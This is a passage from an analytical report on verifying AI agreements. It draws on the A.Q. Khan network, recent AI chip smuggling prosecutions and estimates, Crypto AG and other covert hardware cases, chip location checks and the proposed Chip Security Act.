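Scher sees advantages and disadvantages for verification if AI systems replace human researchers. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But inspectors could monitor AI systems at declared sites far more closely than most societies would let them monitor people. That would not help at a hidden site, where a project that once needed both chips and human experts might need only the chips. Somebody would still have to approve such a project, pay for it and get the hardware, so officials and suppliers could become more useful sources than researchers.

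## Tracking purchases: from the A.Q. Khan network to AI chips

A secret AI project with few researchers would still have to buy hardware. Secret weapons programs have often bought parts abroad because only a few companies could make them. Each purchase leaves records that the buyer can't delete, even if it encrypts its own messages. The seller keeps the order and invoice, the bank keeps a record of the transfer, and the freight company and customs office keep the shipping papers.

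A state also has to order equipment months or years before it can use it, so an intelligence service that spots the order has longer to respond than one that spots the finished plant. The best-known example is the A.Q. Khan network, which sold Pakistani nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs for Urenco's gas centrifuges and the names of firms that supplied the parts. A centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the isotope that bombs need. A bomb program needs thousands of centrifuges, and few factories can make the most delicate parts.

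Khan first bought parts for Pakistan. From the late 1980s he also sold designs and equipment to other governments, and Libya eventually ordered about 10,000 centrifuges. By then the network had divided the work among several countries:

- In Dubai, the Sri Lankan businessman B.S.A. Tahir handled money and shipping.
- In Malaysia, a factory called Scomi Precision Engineering made centrifuge parts.
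- In Switzerland, the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco provided vacuum equipment and technical help.
- In South Africa, an engineering firm built the pipework that would carry gas through the centrifuges.
- In Turkey, workshops supplied motors and power supplies.

Scomi said it had thought its parts were for the oil and gas industry. Dividing the order among suppliers meant that most saw only their own piece, but it also gave intelligence services more places to look.

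According to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence, officials in London knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Over the next few years British and American officers pieced together the network's front companies, finances and factories. One of the CIA's best-placed sources was Urs Tinner, a technical adviser at the network's Malaysian factory.

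In the summer of 2003 the factory sent a consignment to Dubai, where the network loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The papers described the cargo as used machine parts. In early October, after the ship passed through the Suez Canal, its owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Urs Tinner later told Swiss television that he had tipped off the CIA. Even with good information, the searchers missed a container of Turkish parts, which reached Libya some months later.

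Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March 2003, but had not shown them its centrifuges. Within weeks of the seizure it let in American and British experts, and on December 19 it announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. It handed over its equipment and the nuclear warhead drawings the network had sold it. The seizure made it much harder for Libya to keep talking while hiding the centrifuges, but it probably didn't start Libya's change of course, since the talks were already seven months old and Libya badly wanted an end to sanctions.

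Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

### Watching a network or breaking it up

Britain and the United States had watched the network for more than three years before they seized the cargo. The Butler review explains that they waited to learn how far the network reached, and acted once they judged it too dangerous to let Khan continue.

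The two governments had good reason to wait. A raid on one supplier in 2001 would have warned the others and might have exposed the source who made the raid possible. By waiting, the governments learned who was involved and could seize a shipment that Libya would struggle to explain away.

But the network kept trading in the meantime. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 not to arrest Khan, because it wanted to keep watching him. If Lubbers was right, those decisions had very serious consequences, because Khan had not yet sold anything to Iran, North Korea or Libya.

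How long an intelligence service can safely wait before acting depends partly on what the buyer still lacks. By late 2003 Libya had received many centrifuge casings but almost no rotors, the spinning parts that are hardest to make, so it was still far from enriching uranium on a large scale. A service has no such margin with designs, which can be copied as soon as they are delivered. The United States could fly Libya's centrifuges to Tennessee, but when investigators later found electronic warhead designs on the Tinners' computers, nobody could prove how many copies existed.

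### The Tinner family and the shredded files

Urs Tinner began working for the CIA around 2000, and his father and his brother Marco joined him later. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the agency had paid the family as much as $10 million. German police arrested Urs in October 2004 and sent him to Switzerland, which held him without trial for about four years and Marco for more than three.

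Swiss prosecutors held many files from the Tinner family's computers and offices. In November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered officials to destroy the files, and the officials finished by February 2008. The cabinet said it could not risk terrorists obtaining the warhead designs. American officials told the New York Times that Washington had urged the Swiss to destroy the files, mainly because it worried that they would expose the Tinners' work for the CIA. The cabinet also refused to let prosecutors charge the family with working for a foreign intelligence service.

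Shredding the files protected the details of the operation, although newspapers soon reported the Tinners' relationship with the CIA. It also deprived prosecutors of much of their evidence, and a Swiss parliamentary committee later called it disproportionate. Prosecutors eventually found copies of some of the files. The missing ones might have helped the Tinners prove what they had done for the CIA and helped investigators find out who else had bought the designs. In 2012 the Tinners accepted a plea deal, and none of them went back to prison.

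### From the chip factory to the data center

AI chips also come from very few makers and leave a trail of records. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them, other firms supply the memory, and companies such as Super Micro build them into servers. A buyer can divert chips at almost any step.

| Step | Records it leaves | How diversion happens |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | Factory orders and chip designs | A front company orders a banned firm's chips as its own |
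| Building and selling the server | Purchase orders, serial numbers, payments, statements naming the end user | A front company falsely says it will use the servers itself |
| Shipping | Packing lists, freight bills, customs entries | Smugglers relabel the goods or send them on from a third country |
| Installation | Inspection reports, repair requests, power contracts | The owner moves the servers and shows inspectors something else |
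| Use | Customer accounts and bills | A firm abroad rents the chips, so nothing crosses a border |

The largest known diversion at the first step involved Huawei, which has been under a strict American export ban since 2020. According to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC made nearly three million chiplets for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which passed them to Huawei for its Ascend AI processors. Researchers discovered this in October 2024 when they found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei processor. TSMC had already made the chiplets by then, so the discovery showed where Huawei's chips came from but was too late to prevent their production.

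Most known smuggling happens during sale and shipping, often through Southeast Asia. The United States has asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrives there. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted to be sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship".

Investigators often look for details that don't fit together. The House committee reports that in one case, firms in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for shipments whose paperwork named other end users. In another, the buyer was a Florida real estate company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. Such mismatches are useful because a smuggler has to keep the payments, the paperwork and the supposed buyer's business consistent.

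### Three prosecutions

The largest American case concerns three men linked to Super Micro. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user, while workers repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

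Prosecutors say the men filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That December, just before a visit by the US Commerce Department, a camera recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large. Inspectors who only count boxes and read labels can miss a great deal, and the same would be true under an AI treaty.

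In the second case, Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hsu, have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China. In a related part of the case, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The plea deal indicates that 1,776 chips reached China, which is probably far fewer than $160 million would buy. The reported dollar value of a smuggling case can therefore be a poor measure of how much computing power arrived.

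In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers. They called a Taiwan-based Nvidia manager the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China, which would be about 600 chips at the usual eight per server.

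These cases took a long time to become public. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips through mobile networks, points out that investigators reconstructed such diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. Ten months passed between the $510 million of shipments and the indictment, long enough for three 100-day training runs. But the government may have known much earlier, since prosecutors keep quiet while they build a case. Intelligence services may also be watching other networks that prosecutors haven't charged.

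A service that finds a chip network has to decide whether to keep watching it, as Britain and the United States did with Khan's. Following the chips, possibly with hidden trackers, might lead it to the data center they are meant for, which would be more useful than seizing one shipment. But waiting is riskier with chips, because a smuggled server works as soon as someone plugs it in, whereas Libya could do little with centrifuges that had no rotors. If the servers in the $510 million of shipments had the same mix of chips as the whole scheme, they held about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would provide only about a twentieth of that computing power. Watching for a few more weeks might therefore be sensible in the Taiwanese case but reckless with the larger shipments.

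### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, contains the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI counted in two ways and combined the results.

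The first count starts with chips leaving legitimate sales channels. Epoch added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations and got about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

The second count starts with sellers inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass these vendors. This gave a median of about 700,000.

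The first count depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose that 150,000 of the documented H100-equivalents actually reached China. The true total would be 600,000 if investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they had found a tenth, and under 190,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch used a median detection rate of 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those studies are a reasonable place to start, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected about as often as tax evasion.

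The documented total also depends on very few cases. The Super Micro case and another involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up almost 90% of it. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

Other estimates are broadly similar but add little independent support. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was probably unreliable. It used these listings and other reporting to estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch based much of its vendor count on CNAS's work. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure for its cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

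Customs data offers a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive customs in the exporting country but not in China. Some of the gap could also come from goods that pass through Malaysia without officially entering it, and not every server contains AI chips.

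Researchers who count only individual shipments in public records find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These records are good evidence that particular institutions have particular chips, but they cover well under 1% of the trade gap with Malaysia.

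### Where the comparison with Khan fails

A government with no declared enrichment program has almost no innocent reason to order 10,000 centrifuges. AI chips, by contrast, are ordinary commercial goods that Nvidia and its rivals sell by the millions each year and that owners can resell. A chip purchase therefore shows that someone has computing capacity, but not how they intend to use it.

Smuggled chips wouldn't necessarily violate an AI agreement either. Exporting them to China without a license breaks American law, but Epoch notes that selling them within China is legal. China can also buy some advanced chips openly. The House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 licensed H200s could reach Chinese firms. If an agreement required states to declare their chips, a smuggled chip would be evidence of a violation only if its owner failed to declare it.

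Rented computing is a bigger gap. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it because the chips never enter China. The House committee cites a report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Under the assumptions used earlier, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 36 days. Fortune (2025) reports that other Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home. Carrying the data by hand would also keep most of it off the cross-border links that an eavesdropper might monitor.

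The United States tried to close this gap in November 2026. Its new rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Honest applications should show who plans to rent what, but a developer could still rent through a front company, as smugglers do to buy chips.

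Rented chips do help a verifier in one way, because the data center's operator knows how much each customer uses. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by value. Washington might be able to require records from those companies instead of spying to get them. But the data ends in 2024 and relies on public announcements, and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator.

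China's own chips are harder to track through foreign sales records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance. Import records don't show Chinese-made chips, but they can show some of what is used to make them, because Chinese chipmakers still rely on foreign machines and foreign high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. The House committee cites an estimate that memory made in China in 2026 would be enough for only about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors.

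An analyst could use that as a rough ceiling on new production, but stockpiles make it unreliable. Each 910C combines two of the chiplets TSMC made for Sophgo, so three million chiplets would be enough for up to 1.5 million processors if Huawei also had the memory. American officials thought Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. One front company may therefore have supplied enough chiplets for more than seven years of production at that rate.

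### What a chip count proves about a training run

Counting an organisation's chips sets an upper limit on how much training it can do with them. A laboratory with 2,000 H100s would need about 40 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, so an analyst could safely rule out such a run on those chips. To clear the laboratory completely, the analyst would also have to check that it isn't renting others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, and notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on.

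A large count is much less conclusive. At the low end of Epoch's range, China's smuggled chips could complete a 10^27 run in about 100 days if one developer had all of them. At the median estimate, it would take about 44 days, and at the high end about 18. But no one developer is likely to have them all. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, although another described an order for 2,000. Chips scattered among many owners can't easily train one model. A government could gather them, but this would require more deliveries, buildings and power connections, which someone might notice.

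A national total also doesn't show where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its public database with an industry estimate of China's computing capacity and found that the database covered only 10–20% of the total. Scher and Thiergart suggest locating chips as they leave the factory, or through declarations and inspections, and monitoring them from then on. That would work best for new chips, because there is no reliable starting count of the chips that smugglers have already moved.

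Purchase records can't show what the chips are computing either, so an analyst would need other sources. The reports that the House committee collected about the Chinese developer DeepSeek show how this might work. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips. In February 2026 an American official told Reuters that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, and in April Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for that site. Together the reports give a type of chip, a rough number, a likely location and a purpose, and the purpose did not come from purchase records. They don't show how long the chips ran or how much computation the model took, so an analyst couldn't use them to judge whether a run had broken a limit on FLOP.

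## Tracking and listening devices hidden in exported equipment

Purchase records can show who bought an AI chip, but often not where it went afterwards. A device that travels with the equipment could report this directly, and might report much more. People who talk about "chip tracking" can mean any of these:

- A shipment tracker is a small beacon with its own battery, which investigators hide in a crate or server to follow one delivery.
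- A declared location check is a function of the chip or its software that confirms roughly where the chip is, with the buyer's knowledge.
- A covert feature is a change the buyer doesn't know about. It could report on the equipment, weaken its security or switch it off.

| Device | What it could tell a verifier | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment tracker | The route of one delivery, and perhaps the building where it ended | All other deliveries, and anything after the battery dies |
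| Declared location check | Whether a chip is near the place its owner has declared | What the chip is computing, and where it is if it stops answering |
| Covert feature | Possibly the equipment's location, its workload or its users' messages | Equipment that the rival makes itself, and often equipment on isolated networks |

A covert feature could reveal the most, but a government using one would struggle to show the evidence to anyone else. The feature would also work only if the rival bought the equipment.

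### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought it for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed this in February 2020, drawing on internal histories from both agencies.

A cipher machine turns a message into text that looks random. The NSA helped design the machines so that the output of many models contained patterns its codebreakers could use. A few trusted governments got secure versions. Customers transmitted the encrypted messages themselves, and American and German stations intercepted them. The weakened machines therefore didn't need to send any signals of their own, and a customer who checked one for suspicious signals would have found none.

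More than 120 countries bought the company's products. In the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines. American officials read Egyptian messages during the Camp David peace talks of 1978 and Iranian ones during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. They also passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War.

But the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's Western ties. The CIA still learned about both from the messages of other countries that dealt with them. A government verifying an AI agreement could face the same problem, because the rival it most needs to watch is also the most likely to refuse its equipment.

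The secret nearly came out several times. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had fixed the weakness in machines used by Syria, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million. Several customers then suspended their contracts, but according to the CIA's history, Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993. Two years later the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, which the company denied.

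The CIA owned Crypto AG until 2018, so it lost little current intelligence when the operation was exposed in 2020. Switzerland suspended export licenses for a successor firm that had bought the brand and said it had known nothing about the operation. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993. The damage to trust probably matters more today. Crypto AG's staff had denied the rumors for decades, most of them sincerely, so a modern supplier's honest denial is less convincing.

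### Intercepted routers and exploding pagers

A government can intercept equipment in transit and plant devices in it without owning the manufacturer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. According to the document, the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to its targets, took them to a secret location, installed beacons, repacked them and sent them on. In one case, a beacon contacted the NSA after several months and gave it access to the surrounding network.

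This method can target a chosen customer without weakening everyone else's equipment, but it harms a manufacturer that may have done nothing wrong. A photograph with the document showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Barack Obama that such operations undermined confidence in the industry. The company later said it shipped some equipment to decoy addresses to make interception harder.

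In September 2024 Israel used a supply channel to attack Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Pagers belonging to its members exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under license. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the operation.

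The Washington Post reported that Israel had used the walkie-talkies to eavesdrop on Hezbollah for nine years before detonating them. A buyer who finds a hidden listening device therefore can't assume that its only purpose is eavesdropping. Inspection may not help much. According to the same report, Israeli officials believed Hezbollah had taken some of the pagers apart, and might have X-rayed them, without finding the explosive.

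### Trackers in server shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of reaching China. Unnamed sources said the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging or the servers. The practice dates back to at least 1985, when American customs officers put a tracker in a shipment of export-controlled aircraft equipment.

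Trackers can help prosecutors show that a buyer lied about where servers were going, and one that survives the journey could lead a verifier to a hidden data center. But smugglers already look for them. In one American case, court papers quoted a message telling a colleague to check servers carefully for trackers. Smugglers who repack servers, as those in the Super Micro case allegedly did, would also leave behind any tracker in the original packaging.

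A tracker shows only where the equipment has gone. If one stopped transmitting in Malaysia, an analyst couldn't tell whether the servers had reached an honest customer there or someone had found the tracker and thrown it away.

### China's accusation over the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China had already summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

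Nvidia denied the charge. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes a company statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

No public evidence contradicts Nvidia's denial, but the company can't easily prove it. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a buyer who finds nothing suspicious may have missed something. Beijing had commercial reasons to make the accusation, since doubts about the H20 help Chinese chipmakers. But its suspicion could still be genuine, given what the NSA did to Cisco's equipment.

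### How a location check works

The most technical kind of declared check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it should have. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* in kilometers can be at most

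*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

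The check also fails if someone steals the key. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem, because another device holding the key could answer from a permitted place while the real chip ran elsewhere. Keeping the key from a government would probably require better tamper protection than chips now have, so a check that works well against smugglers might not be enough to verify a treaty.

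Imprecise location data is less of a problem for export controls than for treaty verification. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of several data centers around a city holds it.

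It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped responding. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 chips broke, went into storage or lost their connection each year, 5,000 chips would stop responding for innocent reasons. The roughly 600 chips that allegedly reached China in the Taiwanese case would not stand out among them, though investigators might notice if they all stopped in the same week. Someone would then have to visit the site to find out why.

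### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The US Commerce Department uses the records in audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026).

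The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counted. The customers who install it are probably not the ones most likely to hide chips. The new requirement would add some riskier customers, but it wouldn't reach chips that smugglers have already moved. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

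Congress may require location checks by law. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location before they export it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from that July, would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, so an exporter could have complied without adding a tracking function to the chip.

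The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's own staff privately called the measures feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the claim.

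In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three such bills, apparently the same ones. The defense package had still not been released the next day. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%.

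### The case for declared checks

Supporters argue that location checks would let the United States export more chips with less risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says officials must otherwise choose between broad restrictions, which push customers toward Chinese chips, and looser ones, which allow more smuggling. With the checks, officials could approve more sales and spend their limited time on chips that don't respond.

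The smuggling cases strengthen this argument. The Super Micro indictment came ten months after the largest known burst of shipments, whereas a missed weekly chip check would prompt questions within days. Copying a secret key out of a chip is also much harder than moving a serial-number sticker.

Honest customers might also accept the checks if they got something in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, worried that the new export rules would slow legitimate business. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that he nevertheless said his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval.

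### Why a buyer may not believe that a check is only a check

The main objection is that the buyer has to trust the seller about what the function does. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so a customer can read its code, but that doesn't reveal what the firmware or the chip underneath might do. If a chip answers an outside server, the buyer may also wonder what else could use that connection.

A buyer can reduce the risk by routing all the chip's outside traffic through its own gateway and letting through only short replies in a fixed format. That would make it very hard to send out model weights or training data. It wouldn't rule out a hidden shutdown instruction, because the chip could obey one without sending anything. It also wouldn't have protected Crypto AG's customers, who transmitted the weakly encrypted messages themselves.

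American politicians have made the distinction harder to believe. Supporters describe the act as a way to locate chips, but in June its sponsor drafted an amendment that would have officials look for ways to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed" (Huizenga, 2026). Finding out who has accessed a chip could require more information than locating it. Some American commentators have also called for kill switches. A Chinese official who reads these proposals can reasonably wonder whether more demands would follow a location check.

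This objection is much stronger for a government than for a cloud company in Malaysia. The company risks some commercial privacy and gets chips in return. The Chinese government would rely on its main rival's hardware for work that might affect its security. Declared checks are therefore useful against smuggling through third countries, but they are a poor way to verify what China does at home unless China has agreed to them and can examine how they work.

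### The cost of suspicion

After the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and press reports said Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. Reuters found that Cisco had similarly gone from 60 products on a Chinese central government purchasing list in 2012 to none by late 2014, after Snowden's first disclosures. Beijing also wanted to support domestic manufacturers in both cases, so suspicion was probably only part of the reason.

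Distrust doesn't always stop a sale. Beijing later approved purchases of the more powerful H200 by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee says China is moving less demanding work to domestic chips while using H200s to keep its best models competitive. As Iran did with its cipher machines, a government may keep buying equipment it distrusts while it has nothing as good. If so, the United States would lose leverage as Chinese chips improve.

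Each move to a domestic chip also makes outside verification harder, because Chinese-made chips are harder to trace through foreign sales records and don't have to support American location checks. An intelligence service could therefore benefit from a covert feature for a few years, then lose much of its ability to monitor the supply chain if the rival found the feature.

The damage could extend to cooperative verification. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed device called a FlexHEG, a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the work the owner had declared. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But each country would have to allow into its data centers a device with access to its most valuable models. If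 either had recently found a covert feature in imported chips, it would have good reason to refuse.

One partial remedy is to take apart a random sample of the devices and install the rest. If a manufacturer had secretly altered 10 of 100 devices, inspectors who examined 20 would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one altered device. They would still have to recognise the alteration, which Hezbollah apparently failed to do with its pagers. If the weakness were part of the design, as it was in many of Crypto AG's machines, every device would have it, and inspectors would have no clean one for comparison. Both countries would therefore need to agree on the design, watch the manufacturing and inspect the finished devices.

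## Judging what a rival's model can do

Suppose an analyst concludes from purchase records and a scheduler log that a rival trained a model on 29,000 H100s for 100 days, using about 10^26 FLOP. That would violate an agreement that caps computation below that level, but under an agreement that caps capability it would only be a reason to look further, because two developers with the same chips and schedule can produce models with very different capabilities.

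### Misjudging the SS-19

American analysts misjudged the accuracy of the Soviet SS-19 missile, which they had watched for more than a decade. The Soviet Union began flight-testing it in 1973 and eventually deployed about 360, with six warheads each. In July 1985 the National Journal reported that the CIA now thought the missile was more than a third less accurate than the agency had previously estimated. Analysts could measure where test warheads fell, but they couldn't be sure where Soviet engineers had aimed them, so they had to infer much of the guidance system's error.

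A modest change in accuracy makes a large difference against a hardened missile silo. If *R* is the distance within which a warhead destroys the silo, and *C* is the radius within which half of all warheads land, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

*P* = 1 − 0.5^[(*R*/*C*)²]

With an illustrative *R* of 400 meters and *C* of 250 meters, one warhead has an 83% chance of destroying a silo, and an attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos leaves about 29 standing. If *C* is actually a third larger, the chance falls to 63% and about 136 silos survive.

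Critics of SALT II, and later the Reagan administration, argued that the SS-18 and SS-19 could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. This "window of vulnerability" was a main argument for the new American MX missile. The revision weakened the argument, since SS-19s carried about 40% of the warheads on the two types, but did not refute it, because the SS-18s alone carried about three warheads for every American silo. Congress had by then already paid for the first MX missiles.

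### From computation to capability

An AI analyst who starts from a training run has several more steps to get wrong.

The first is the efficiency of the training methods. If efficiency triples each year, as Rahman assumed, a developer can achieve with 10^26 FLOP what took 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. Outsiders can read published methods, but laboratories keep some of their best ones secret.

A developer that filters junk and repetition out of its training data gets a better model from the same computation. A training run may also have a narrower purpose than the analyst assumes, such as predicting weather or generating video, and the model may then have no dangerous abilities.

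After the main training run, developers train the model further. In one common method, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check, and the training rewards correct answers. The Institute for Progress calls this a key driver of recent progress, but notes that people outside the companies have a poor understanding of how the amount of this training affects capability. Analysts therefore can't simply use American experience to judge how much it improves a rival's model.

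As Daley noted, reasoning models can do more if they compute for longer. A government with 29,000 idle chips after a training run can let a model run longer, and can try a hard problem many more times than an ordinary customer can.

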